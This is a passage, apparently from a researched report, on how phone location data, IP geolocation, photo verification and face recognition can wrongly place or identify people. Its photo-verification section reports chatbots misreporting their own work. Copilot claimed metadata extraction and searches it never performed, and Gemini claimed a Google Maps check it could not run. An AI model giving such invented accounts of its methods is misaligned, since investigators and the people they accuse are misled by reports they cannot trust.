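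Roberts's new lawyers challenged the plea in federal court, where experts said it was virtually impossible to pinpoint a phone from one mast. A judge ordered the prosecutor to hand over his records, and the head of the public defender's office said none of them supported the claim. New DNA tests also linked the body to a man imprisoned for raping and trying to strangle a former girlfriend. He denies killing Williams.

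In April 2014 the judge, Malcolm Marsh, found that a reasonable jury would probably not have convicted Roberts. The Associated Press reported that he also found that her lawyer had failed to get an independent opinion on the phone evidence, and that she would otherwise probably have insisted on a trial. She left prison in May. The National Registry of Exonerations includes her case, although the prosecutor said he still believed she was guilty. Because she had pleaded guilty, no jury heard the phone evidence and no defence lawyer cross-examined the technician.

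### What cell-site records can show

Cell-site records are better at showing where a phone was not than where it was. Suppose that at 02:14, when the dental practice's server recorded the login from Mara Lind's home, her phone received a text message through a mast 180 kilometres away. No antenna there could serve a phone in her house, so her phone was somewhere else, even if its exact location is unknown. An investigator would still need evidence that she had the phone with her.

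Several records together can also support a claim that one record can't. If Lind's phone used a series of masts along the railway, at times that fit the timetable, it was probably on the train. Deloitte's guidance, which Lentz and Sunde summarise, gives more weight to repeated connections with the same mast. But if a phone never moved, ten connections in an hour provide little more evidence than one.

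Investigators can measure how much a record is worth. Suppose a suspect's phone used cell X at the time of a burglary, and the suspect says he was at home, two kilometres away. An examiner takes a similar phone on the same network to the burgled house and makes 50 test calls, 40 of which use cell X. At the suspect's home, 10 of 50 calls do. The likelihood ratio is then:

(40 / 50) / (10 / 50) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

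This is useful but modest support for the claim that he was at the burgled house. If none of the 50 calls from his home had used cell X, the ratio would still be finite, because calls from there might use cell X too rarely to show up in a sample of 50. A standard approximation puts the upper 95 per cent limit on the true rate of such calls at 3/50, or 6 per cent, which gives a cautious ratio of about 13. If the suspect instead says he was visiting the house next door to the burglary, the ratio is probably close to 1, because cell X is likely to serve both houses equally well.

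According to Forensic Resources, a defence expert in the Roberts case testified that it is not testable or reliable science to say a phone always uses the nearest mast. A survey doesn't rely on that assumption, because it measures which cells serve a particular place. It can still mislead if the examiner arrives months later, after the company has adjusted its antennas or the trees have come into leaf. The phone's model and the load on the network may matter too. After the scandal, the Danish justice minister's list of 13 reforms included equipment for measuring coverage at specific places.

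### Satellites, Wi-Fi and the accuracy radius

Phones also estimate their own position, and apps may store the result or send it to a company. Outdoors, phones mostly use satellites. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and the phone calculates its distance from each one using the time the signal took to arrive. It needs at least four satellites because it has to solve for three coordinates and the error of its own clock. The signals travel at the speed of light, so a timing error of a ten-millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by 30 metres. A signal that bounces off a building arrives late and makes the satellite seem further away than it is.

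Indoors, where satellite signals are weak, a phone can use Wi-Fi to estimate its location. It sends a list of the routers it detects to a location service, which looks up where those routers were when other phones reported them. If a family moves and takes its router, the service may place their phones at the old address until someone's phone reports the router's new location.

A location estimate usually consists of a latitude, a longitude and an accuracy radius. Android, Google's phone software, defines the radius so that the phone has a 68 per cent chance of being inside the circle. About one phone in three is therefore outside it by design. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, a circle that contains 95 per cent of phones has to be about 1.6 times as wide, so a stated radius of 20 metres would become 32. Even the wider circle is probably too small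 for the worst cases, because a moved router can put an estimate off by many kilometres.

*Chatrie v United States*, a guide by the law firm Varghese Summersett, puts the precision of Google's Location History at about 20 metres and that of cell-site records at between an eighth of a mile and several miles. Google's data was therefore far more useful for finding out who had been at a crime scene, but it was still often too coarse to separate the customers in a shop from the people walking past. On a street of terraced houses, each five metres wide, a circle with a radius of 20 metres spans eight front doors, but a program that converts the coordinates into a postal address will still return a single address.

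### Geofence warrants

A geofence warrant orders a company to identify devices that were in a given area at a given time. Police usually ask a phone company about a suspect's phone, but a geofence warrant gives them a list of candidates when they have no suspect. Typically, the company first lists the devices without names, police ask for more data on some of them, and the company then names the owners of a few.

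Suppose police draw a circle around a burgled house and get a list of 20 phones. The burglar may have left his phone at home or turned location services off, so say there is an even chance that his phone is on the list. Each phone then has, on average, a 0.5 / 20, or 2.5 per cent, chance of being his. Police may next look for suspicious movements, such as a phone that passed the house three times. A burglar checking for occupants would produce that pattern, but so would a neighbour cycling laps.

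Position estimates also cause errors at the edge of the circle. If the company counts every phone whose estimated position is inside, it will include some that were on the road outside and miss some that were in the house. Also, if a woman gives her old phone to her nephew without logging out of her account, his movements may appear under her name.

The US Supreme Court considered this kind of search in Okello Chatrie's case. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019 and left with $195,000. Police identified Chatrie through a geofence warrant for Google's data. The court heard the case on 27 April 2026 and ruled on 29 June that obtaining the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

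The vote was 6 to 3. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito dissented. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court had already protected cell-site records covering days or months. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) points out that the police in Chatrie's case had asked for only two hours of data.

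Chatrie has not yet won his case, because the police had a warrant. The Supreme Court sent the case back to an appeals court to decide whether that warrant was reasonable. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, the lower courts must now consider whether it met two requirements: probable cause, which means police had good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and particularity, which means the warrant described specifically what they could search.

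The low probability for each phone affects both requirements. A defendant can object that police had no particular reason to suspect the owners of the other 19 phones. Prosecutors can reply that a search warrant requires probable cause to expect evidence in the place searched, not suspicion of everyone whose data is there. Even if the courts accept the prosecutors' argument, it justifies only the search and doesn't make any person on the list likely to be the offender.

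Between 2023 and 2025, Google moved Location History data from its own servers to users' phones, so it can no longer search everyone's history as it did for the Chatrie warrant. But other companies hold location data too, and Varghese Summersett names Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber as occasional sources.

### Locating an internet address

An internet provider can identify the customer using an IP address. A geolocation database, which anyone can consult, only estimates where that address is being used. The companies that run these databases combine public registers of address blocks with clues such as network delays and locations that users have shared.

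The databases generally identify the right country but are much less reliable for towns. A mobile network may send a whole region's traffic through a few gateways, so a database may place a customer in a distant city. Someone who uses a virtual private network, which relays traffic through another computer, will appear to be wherever that computer is.

A more dangerous error arises when a database has only a rough location for an IP address but has to return exact coordinates. If the database can place an address only somewhere in Britain, it may return a default point chosen by its designers, such as latitude 54.0, longitude −2.5, which is in the hills of north Lancashire. It will return that same point for every British address it can't place more precisely. Anyone who looks up the point on a map will find the nearest farmhouse and may wrongly conclude that many fraudsters live there.

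AFP's report on the Danish errors mentioned similar faults that had caused households in the United States and South Africa to be wrongly identified as the scene of many crimes. A default point could produce this pattern. Unrelated victims would complain, and each new complaint would seem to confirm the others, although they all depended on the same database entry.

An AI agent could make this mistake in seconds. Asked to trace the sender of a threatening email, it might look up the sender's internet address and get the default coordinates for Britain, use a mapping tool to convert them into the nearest postal address, and then search the web for whoever lives there. Each tool returns a valid result for its input. The result narrows from a country to a point, a house and a name, but the only evidence of location is still that the sender was probably in Britain.

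Some databases include an accuracy radius. An agent that kept the radius through every step would see that a circle hundreds of kilometres wide contains millions of homes. If there is no radius, the agent can check how many unrelated internet addresses share exactly the same coordinates. The database's designers can prevent the problem more simply by returning only the country, such as "United Kingdom", and leaving the coordinates blank.

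## Where and when a photograph was taken

A photograph usually reaches an investigator with a claim about what it shows, such as last week's flood or Saturday's riot. If the claim gives the wrong place or date, anyone recognisable in the photograph will appear to have been at an event they may have had nothing to do with. An investigator can check the claim by reading the image file's metadata, searching for an earlier copy, or working out the place and time from what the picture shows. These methods rely on different evidence and fail for different reasons, so investigators should report which one they used.

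### Metadata in the file

Most phones and digital cameras write metadata called EXIF into each photo. It can include the date and time, the camera model and, if the owner allows it, the coordinates. Suppose Mara Lind, accused of copying her employer's patient list at 02:14, shows investigators a photo of a station platform that she says she took from the train. The EXIF time is 02:20:31, and the coordinates match a station 180 kilometres from her home. If both entries are right, the phone that took the photo was at that station six minutes after the list was copied. But a friend could have taken the photo and sent her the file. Investigators could compare the recorded camera model with her phone's, although millions of people own the same model.

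The time and location recorded in a photograph can each be wrong without any tampering. The main EXIF time field holds local time with no UTC offset, and many cameras leave the separate offset field empty, so the time on a traveller's photo can be hours off. The coordinates come from the phone's estimate of its position, and a phone that has not updated that estimate recently may record an old one. Even correct coordinates give the position of the camera, which may be 20 kilometres from the mountain in the photo.

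The software developer Simon Willison posted a chatbot's answer that weighed two explanations for a suspicious file. According to the answer Willison (2025) reproduced, either somebody had re-encoded a Street View image with false or default metadata, or the camera had stale GPS data. One explanation may involve deceit and the other is an ordinary fault, but both can produce the same wrong coordinates. (Forgers can edit EXIF easily, and some cameras now sign their images so that later changes show.)

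More often, a photograph has no metadata. Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using public sources, deleted the EXIF data from its pictures when it first tested chatbots in 2023. According to the results, which the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) republished, most images such researchers handle have no EXIF data because many social media platforms remove it on upload. A screenshot of a photo doesn't keep the original's EXIF data either, so missing metadata is not a sign of deception.

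### Earlier copies of the picture

A reverse image search reduces a picture to a numerical fingerprint of its colours, shapes and textures, then looks for similar fingerprints among the images the search service has indexed.

An image search match shows only the latest date a photo could have been taken. If a news site published the photo on 3 May 2022, it can't show a flood in 2025, but the photographer may have taken it on 2 May or ten years earlier. Image search is therefore good at exposing old pictures that people repost as new. *SAFE-MR* (2026), which presents a system for checking rumours, points out that a flood photo can be genuine even when the stated place and date are false. Checking the image for signs of editing would not reveal the error.

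The place and exact date come from the page that carries the matching picture, so somebody has to judge whether that page is reliable. *EviScene* (2026) instructs an AI agent that checks images to treat reverse-image results as "unverified candidates, not proof of a match" and to establish the place and date from information that addresses them directly. Counting matches doesn't help much because several pages may have copied one source, as *SAFE-MR* warns. The date on a page can also mislead. If an editor adds a new photo to an old article, the page may still show the old date, and a real picture of a recent event will seem years old.

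An image search often finds nothing, since the photo may be an hour old or people may have shared it only in private groups. An empty result does not show that a picture is new, let alone fake. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for such cases, which links a picture to relevant articles in an archive of more than 85,000 news articles and infers the picture's date and location from their metadata. The program outperformed earlier methods on a set of news photos, but an article about a similar event could easily supply the wrong date.

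### What the picture shows

The remaining method is to reason from visible clues. Radu Casapu won the 2025 world championship in GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where Google took a Street View image. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how he located a picture of a country road. A house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed this to northern Portugal or Galicia, in north-western Spain. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he chose Galicia.

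Casapu's clues helped because each was more common in some of the remaining places than in others. Even a noticeable clue would not have helped if it had been equally common in all of them.

Visible clues are less useful for dating a photograph than for locating it. A car model or a phone sets an earliest possible year, but people keep cars for decades. *Seeing Time* (2026), a test of how well models date pictures, uses 2,077 photos taken between 1952 and 2025. It excludes some generic cityscapes because they show no vehicle, technology or clothing that a model could use to work out the year. It also excludes photos with a year written on a banner or sign, since a model could read the year there. Real casework includes both kinds of picture. The right answer for a generic cityscape may be that nobody can date it, and the year on a banner may refer to an anniversary rather than the year of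 the photo.

Shadows provide a more precise check. If a post's shadow on level ground is as long as the post is tall, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. In London on 30 October the sun never gets higher than about 25 degrees, so a photo with that shadow can't be from London on that date. It could still be from London on many days between early April and early September, or from many other places. *GEOCONTEXT* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a 2018 program that compared the sun's position, inferred from a single shadow, with the position implied by the claimed time and place. It caught 91.5 per cent of falsified photos. An investigator would also need to know what share of genuine photos it flagged to judge how far to trust its flags.

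### Seven chatbots and ten press photographs

CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes a test that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran in August 2025. The researchers gave seven chatbots ten pictures by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. News outlets had published all ten, so a fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly with a reverse image search. Across 280 queries, 14 answers (5 per cent) had the right place, date and photographer. An answer with the right place and date still failed if it named the wrong photographer. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, succeeded just over a quarter of the time. The chatbots did best on places and worst on photographers.

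The chatbots mostly described the picture in words and searched for those words, when they should have looked for a match to the picture itself. One of them, o4-mini-high, mistook a photo of a house wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one from the war in Ukraine. The same description, a partly collapsed ceiling in a kitchen, fitted both the Moroccan photo and one from Ukraine.

Another photo showed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia on 30 October 2024. Perplexity, a search chatbot, picked out a Spanish-style number plate, southern European buildings and muddy brown water, and correctly identified the place, date and photographer. This was the only one of the ten photos for which it got all three right. Grok, xAI's chatbot, also picked out the plate and the buildings, but it gave more weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach". It narrowed the location to Venice Beach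 in California or Venice in Italy, and concluded that the photo showed floods in Venice, Italy, because the other clues pointed to Europe.

People wear shirts with place names all over the world, so this one was about as likely to appear in Valencia as in Venice. Once Grok had narrowed the location to two wrong answers, sound evidence for Spain only helped it choose between them. A search for the date of a flood in Venice could then lead to 30 October 2024 in Valencia only by luck. Across the test, CJR found that when a chatbot got the place wrong, it often got the date and photographer wrong as well. Mistaking a person's identity could also lead to the wrong date, as when most of the chatbots recognised the Vatican in a photo of Pope Leo XIV but took him for one of his predecessors.

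Every chatbot also called at least one of the real photos AI-generated. GPT-5 gave that label to a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza, on the grounds that a thorough search had not found it in reputable outlets. The photo had been published, but the search missed it.

Microsoft's Copilot invented its evidence when researchers asked it about a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar. It reported that it had extracted EXIF metadata, searched for the image with three services, analysed the sun's position and checked US copyright records, but the researchers had uploaded a screenshot that contained no EXIF data. Copilot concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025. Its report described the methods a careful investigator would use, so a reader who judged it by its thoroughness would have rated it highly. To check whether the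 searches had taken place, the reader would have needed a log made by the software that runs them.

### Bellingcat's holiday photographs

Bellingcat's trials isolated visual reasoning better, because they used the staff's own holiday photos. In June 2025 Bellingcat ran 500 tests with 25 pictures from every continent. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, and Google Lens, an image search tool, beat most of the other models. Two months later it repeated the trial with newer models and 20 of the pictures, leaving out five that Bellingcat had since published. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google's AI Mode came first and that GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high.

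One picture showed a beach hotel in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most older models got the country right, but many chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. Scheveningen's wheel stands on a pier, so the dunes should have ruled it out. Two versions of GPT-5 chose a beach in France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk.

With only 20 photos, small differences in rank mean little. The drop from o4-mini-high to GPT-5 matters more to anyone who relies on such a tool, because OpenAI removed the older model from its menu when it released the new one. An agency that tested its chatbot in June could have been using a worse one in August without changing anything.

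### Right country, unreliable reasons

By 2026 the best models were close to the best human players at naming the country. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with Casapu and two other leading GeoGuessr players on Street View scenes. Georgia Tech's summary gives 90 per cent for the best model and 96 per cent for the players, but the detailed figures are closer. Casapu scored 97.3 per cent and the other two 96.7 and 90.0, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.2, beating one of the players. The players' percentages seem to come from the 150 scenes that all three attempted, whereas the models answered 500, so a gap of a point or two means little. The players also used a few aids that the models lacked, such as a compass.

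The models were much worse at explaining their answers. A language model scored each explanation from 0 to 100 on how well its points matched those of an expert. The players' explanations averaged about 57 when compared with one another, since two people can reach the right country through different clues. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. As a baseline, a language model wrote explanations after being told the location but not shown the picture, and these scored 18. The small open models Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 did hardly better than this baseline, scoring 24 and 22.

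Some of the explanations would mislead an investigator badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a roadside post the most definitive evidence that a scene was in Germany, but the scene was in Czechia. It correctly placed another scene in Ukraine but added that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact location, although it had no access to Google Maps. James Hays, one of the researchers, thinks the models recognise a country from many features at once and then go "hunting for evidence to support that". If he is right, the listed clues are not the reasons for the answer, and checking them does not show how the model reached it. Checking them is still worthwhile, because a clue that is in the picture supports the answer even if the model identified it afterwards.

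Knowing which country a photograph was taken in is also far too imprecise to connect someone with an event. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, in November 2026. The models could turn, zoom and move through Street View. On 42 rounds from GeoGuessr world finals, the best model, Opus 4.8, scored the equivalent of a 207-kilometre miss. The better of the two finalists in each round scored the equivalent of a 70-kilometre miss. The comparison is rough, because the players had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map. When the models could not move, Opus 4.8 improved to the equivalent of about 110 kilometres.

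The five models that were best at naming places got the country right in 22 to 24 of 27 questions, but the street right in only three to five of 11. Eleven questions is a small sample, but *ERGeoBench* (2026), which used 2,207 panoramas, also found that models could infer broad geographic facts but struggled with exact positions. Newer models may do better.

The scoring in Mao and colleagues' test discouraged abstention because a model earned nothing for saying it did not know and at least something for any guess. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 often abstained and finished near the bottom. On the non-championship locations they did answer, they averaged 4,324 and 4,419 points out of 5,000, ahead of GPT-5.4, which answered every question and averaged 4,221. They may have skipped the hardest scenes, which would be desirable in an investigator.

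### Where the models know the streets

Accuracy also depends heavily on where in the world a photograph was taken. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) built EarthWhere, a test that includes 310 pictures from videos in which people work out locations. The 122 from YouTube mostly show Europe and America, and the 188 from Bilibili, a Chinese video site, mostly show China. When asked for coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search came within a kilometre on 65.6 per cent of the YouTube pictures and 6.4 per cent of the Bilibili ones. When asked for a place name, the models without web search averaged about 61 per cent on YouTube and 18 per cent on Bilibili.

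Some of this gap may be because the Bilibili pictures were harder for anyone to place. But *From Pixels to Places* (2025) found a similar pattern in ten models, which did better in North America and Western Europe than in regions with less data. A police force in Lagos or Chengdu therefore can't assume that accuracy measured on Western streets applies to its own cases.

Web search did not reliably help. On EarthWhere's country questions, where the pictures held few clues, GPT-4o scored 13.2 percentage points lower with web search. On the street-level questions, which had more detail to search for, models improved slightly on average. Mao and colleagues also got mixed results a year later. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its championship score with web search, mainly because it stopped abstaining, while Gemini 3.5 Flash used up its steps on searches and scored zero in all 42 rounds.

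### Vague hints and false claims

People often tell a chatbot roughly where they took a picture. Zhang and Wang tested the effect of such hints on five models, using street-level photos from 109 sites in 30 cities. They added a true but vague hint, "I took this photo near X", where X was a real place between 0.5 and 6 kilometres away.

The models repeated the hint as their answer about a quarter of the time. They did so almost as often when the hint was off by several kilometres (24.6 per cent) as when it was within 1.5 kilometres of the true location (27.4 per cent). At the 65 sites where models usually failed without a hint, the typical answer was about as far from the true location as the hint, at least for hints within 3 kilometres. Pictures of the other 44 sites had more usable clues, and the models relied less on the hint there.

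A warning that the user might be mistaken made the models repeat the hint less often at both kinds of site. It raised accuracy from 55.2 to 59.2 per cent where the picture was informative, but had no clear effect on accuracy where it wasn't. A model that trusts the hint less still needs other evidence to locate the photograph. The models could not answer "unknown" in the test, so the results probably overstate how often they would repeat a hint if they could abstain. An investigator may unintentionally impose the same restriction, for instance by using a form that requires a location.

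If a detective tells a model that a photo was probably taken near the station, and the model names the station, its answer may not be based on anything in the picture. The detective's guess can then look like two pieces of evidence. To avoid this, the detective could ask for a location first and mention the station afterwards.

Zhang and Wang then asked the models to check claims about where a photo was taken. They gave a model a photo and the name of a place, and asked whether the photographer had been within 150 metres of that place. A delivery company might ask the same question about a driver's photo. The false claims named places up to 6 kilometres away.

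| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | Share of false acceptances with confidence of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 2.7 | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 3.6 | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 1.6 | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 2.4 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 1.3 | 65.0% |

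The likelihood ratio is the second column divided by the third. If a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true beforehand, a "yes" from Gemini 3.6 Flash raises that to about 73 per cent. Yet the model's median stated confidence in the claims it wrongly accepted was 0.95. Across all five models, 83.8 per cent of wrongly accepted claims had a stated confidence of at least 0.8. A company that acted only on confident answers would therefore keep most of the mistakes, unless it used Claude Opus 5. That model, however, rejected more than half of the true claims.

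The models did use the pictures. When Zhang and Wang swapped in a photo from another continent, false acceptances fell from 37.7 to 5.0 per cent. The models had most trouble with places just outside the 150 metres, where they also scored lowest on a separate measure of how well they told true claims from false ones. A photo could therefore help refute a claim that someone was in another country but be nearly useless for deciding which of two neighbouring streets they were on.

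### News footage in 2026

In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing chatbots on claims that were circulating at the time. Just before publishing an article on a claim, its reporters put a neutral question about it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Many involved AI-generated pictures that a chatbot called real, but in other cases a chatbot gave the wrong place or date for real footage.

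Grok said that two fires, one in Saudi Arabia in 2022 and one near Glasgow Central Station, were in Tel Aviv and had been caused by Iranian missiles. ChatGPT also placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv, named the street, and said the video matched footage that an Israeli outlet had posted on 26 October 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook a Catholic procession in Poland for a protest in Southampton over a man's death. ChatGPT and three Gemini models said that a video of a Unite the Kingdom march in September 2025 showed the one in May 2026. If police had used that answer to look for people who attended the May march, they would have been searching for people who may not have been there.

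Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors do not give an error rate. OpenAI replied that the charity had used a developer interface, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. Supplying links could well have affected the results, because a model may be unable to open them. In that case the correct answer is that the video could not be viewed, but ChatGPT named a street in Tel Aviv. X did not comment on Grok's errors.

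Google said the models were out of date and the developer channel was unrepresentative. It added that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. However, Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the charity's articles were already online. Several chatbots had already corrected their answers by citing those articles. Google's result may show that the website uses better models, or only that Gemini could now look up the answer. A fair retest would need footage that nobody had publicly fact-checked.

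## Face recognition

Face recognition software performs two tasks, verification and identification. Verification compares two images, such as a traveller's face and a passport photo, and decides whether they show the same person. Identification searches a large collection of images for the faces most like the one in a given image. Police use identification when they have a picture of a suspect but no name. It is much harder to do reliably than verification.

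### From a still image to a warrant

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person that is often a still from a security camera. The software finds the face, and a neural network converts it into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on huge numbers of photographs so that pictures of the same person produce more similar templates than pictures of different people.

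The software then compares the template with those in a gallery, a collection of photographs labelled with names. Police in Florida share a gallery called FACES. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in court for a wrongly arrested man, FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driving licence photos. At least 196 agencies could use it.

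Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the scale depends on the program. Patrick Grother runs face recognition tests at NIST, the US standards institute. His *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) lists the scores that different programs gave to the same two photos of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. A program from 2025 gave them 0.41, a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers score that high on its scale. A program from 2014 gave them a higher score, 0.56, but one in 500 pairs of strangers score that high on its scale, so the result counted as a failed match. A third program gave them 6,804. A detective who doesn't know a program's scale therefore can't tell from the score how strong a match is.

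The software sorts the gallery by score and returns the top candidates. An analyst looks through them and may send one name to the detective on the case. The detective typically shows a witness a photo line-up, in which the candidate's picture appears among five pictures of other people, called fillers. If the witness picks the candidate, the detective asks a judge for an arrest warrant.

When a face recognition match is passed from person to person, each may know less about the search than the one before. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, describe how a bank investigator sent a fraudster's picture to a national mailing list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name and photo of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition software had identified her,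 but not who had run it or how. Police in two other counties learned only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Williams spent six months in jail, although she had never been to Maryland.

### Why somebody always comes first

Ranking faces by similarity puts one at the top whether or not the culprit is in the gallery. Grother distinguishes between searches that return a fixed number of candidates, such as the top eight, however low their scores, and searches that return only candidates above a threshold, which may return nobody. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) treats accuracy without a threshold as the relevant measure for police investigations, because a person is supposed to review the candidates. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, every candidate that person reviews will be innocent.

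Suppose the culprit is in the database in half of a police force's cases, and the program always ranks him first when he is. The top candidate will still be innocent in the other half, and a better program can't reduce that share. Grother writes that a search will succeed every time if the program is recent and among the best, the photos are good enough and weren't taken too many years apart, and the person is in the database. Police can check the program and the photos, but they usually can't check whether the culprit is in the database, because they don't know who he is.

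A larger gallery is more likely to contain the culprit, but it also contains closer lookalikes. The most similar stranger among 38 million people will usually look more like the culprit than the most similar among 10,000, which makes a false match harder for an analyst or a witness to notice.

### How many strangers match

A threshold removes weak candidates, and the number of wrong ones that remain depends on the size of the gallery. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. When the culprit isn't in the gallery:

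expected false matches = gallery size × false match rate

Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, which unlocks its phones. That is very low for a phone, which compares a stranger's face only with its owner's. At the same rate, a police search of 38.5 million photos would produce 38.5 false matches on average.

| False match rate | Gallery of 10,000 | Gallery of 1.6 million | Gallery of 38.5 million |
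|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 48 | 1,155 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1.6 | 38.5 |
| 2 in a billion | 0.00002 | 0.003 | 0.08 |

The bottom row is roughly what the best programs achieve with good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises NIST's tests. The best program searched for mugshots in a gallery of 1.6 million other mugshots. It produced a false match in about 0.3 per cent of searches for people who were not there, and missed about 0.05 per cent of those who were. Dividing 0.003 by 1.6 million gives a false match rate of about 2 in a billion. At that rate, about one search in 13 of the Florida gallery would return a stranger if the person sought was not in it. (The formula treats every photo as a different, unrelated person, which is a simplification. Some people have several photos,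 and identical twins defeat most programs.)

Police could raise the threshold further, but they would then miss more culprits.

### Good photographs and bad ones

Error rates on mugshot searches fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025, and the best programs can now identify people from some very difficult photos. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it using photos of himself from other years. In this year's version of the test, programs ranked him first from a photo in shadow and from one with his head turned 90 degrees. The test used only one man, who was known to be in the gallery, so it can't show how often a program would match a photo to the wrong person.

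Ordinary changes in conditions still raise error rates. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the program that did best on mugshots missed about one person in 500 in that test, but one in 30 when it searched for kiosk camera photos in a gallery of visa photos. A miss can also harm an innocent person, because when the program fails to recognise the culprit, it ranks somebody else first.

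Poor images can also raise the false match rate. Grother shows that an image of only 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a photo of a different person, and that false matches increase as the head turns away from the camera. A threshold chosen using passport-style photos may therefore produce a higher false match rate on security camera stills. If a bad still raised the rate from 2 in a billion to 2 in a million, the expected number of false matches in the Florida gallery would rise from 0.08 to 77. Sharpening the still with AI wouldn't help, because the software would invent the missing detail.

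Nobody has a reliable error rate for face recognition on the kinds of pictures that police often use. According to the Federation, researchers lack large collections of photos taken in difficult conditions and labeled with each person's identity and demographic group. The ACLU adds that testing laboratories don't have the gallery that a local police force searches. Better cameras would solve only part of the problem. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says that false matches occur even in flawless pictures, mainly when two people's faces are alike.

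### Who gets the false matches

False matches are much more common in some groups than in others. NIST measures this by comparing good portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, with the threshold set to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. The Federation reports that, for the ten best programs, the average rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. For the top program in March 2025, the rate ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

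Those extreme figures come from small groups, and photos filed under the wrong name can inflate them. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice the difference between racial groups is a factor of about 1.5. Misses vary much less between groups than false matches do.

The gap in false match rates between groups depends heavily on the choice of program. In one result in NIST's slides on searches, East Asian women got false matches about 200 times as often as European women, while in another no group exceeded three times the rate of Eastern European women. The make-up of the gallery also contributes, because the more people it holds from a given group, the more likely it is to include a lookalike. NIST's gallery held 94,115 women born in East Asia and 27,994 born in Eastern Europe, which accounts for a factor of only about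 3.4 out of the 200. In 2019 NIST found that the programs with the smallest differences between groups were among the most accurate, so a police force wouldn't necessarily have to give up accuracy to get a fairer program.

Yu and Wessler say that most of the known victims of these arrests in the US are Black. The test results probably explain part of this, but the over-representation of Black people in mugshot galleries and the way officers treat a match may also contribute.

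### A line-up built around a lookalike

When a witness picks the software's candidate from a line-up, that choice is not independent of the software's match. The software selected the candidate because he looks like the culprit, and police then chose fillers who look like the candidate. Even if he is innocent, he will usually be the closest of the six to the face the witness remembers.

Suppose that a witness picks the culprit 70 per cent of the time when he is in the line-up. If police had found an innocent suspect through a mistyped phone number, the witness might pick him 10 per cent of the time, about as often as any filler. Picking the suspect would then have a likelihood ratio of 70 / 10 = 7. If a face search had found him, his resemblance to the culprit might raise the 10 per cent to 50, and the ratio would be only 1.4. The witness behaves the same way in both cases and may be just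 as confident. (The percentages are invented, and real ones would depend on the witness and the pictures.)

The ACLU complaint counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the US after face searches, and says that in more than half of them a witness picked the innocent candidate from a line-up. This doesn't show how often witnesses make that mistake, because if a witness rejects the candidate, the police may not make an arrest, and then the case isn't counted.

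Like the witness, an officer who compares the two pictures and agrees that the faces are similar adds little evidence, because the software has already established that. Even professional face examiners made errors about 30 per cent of the time on average in simulated searches, according to the complaint.

### Robert Williams

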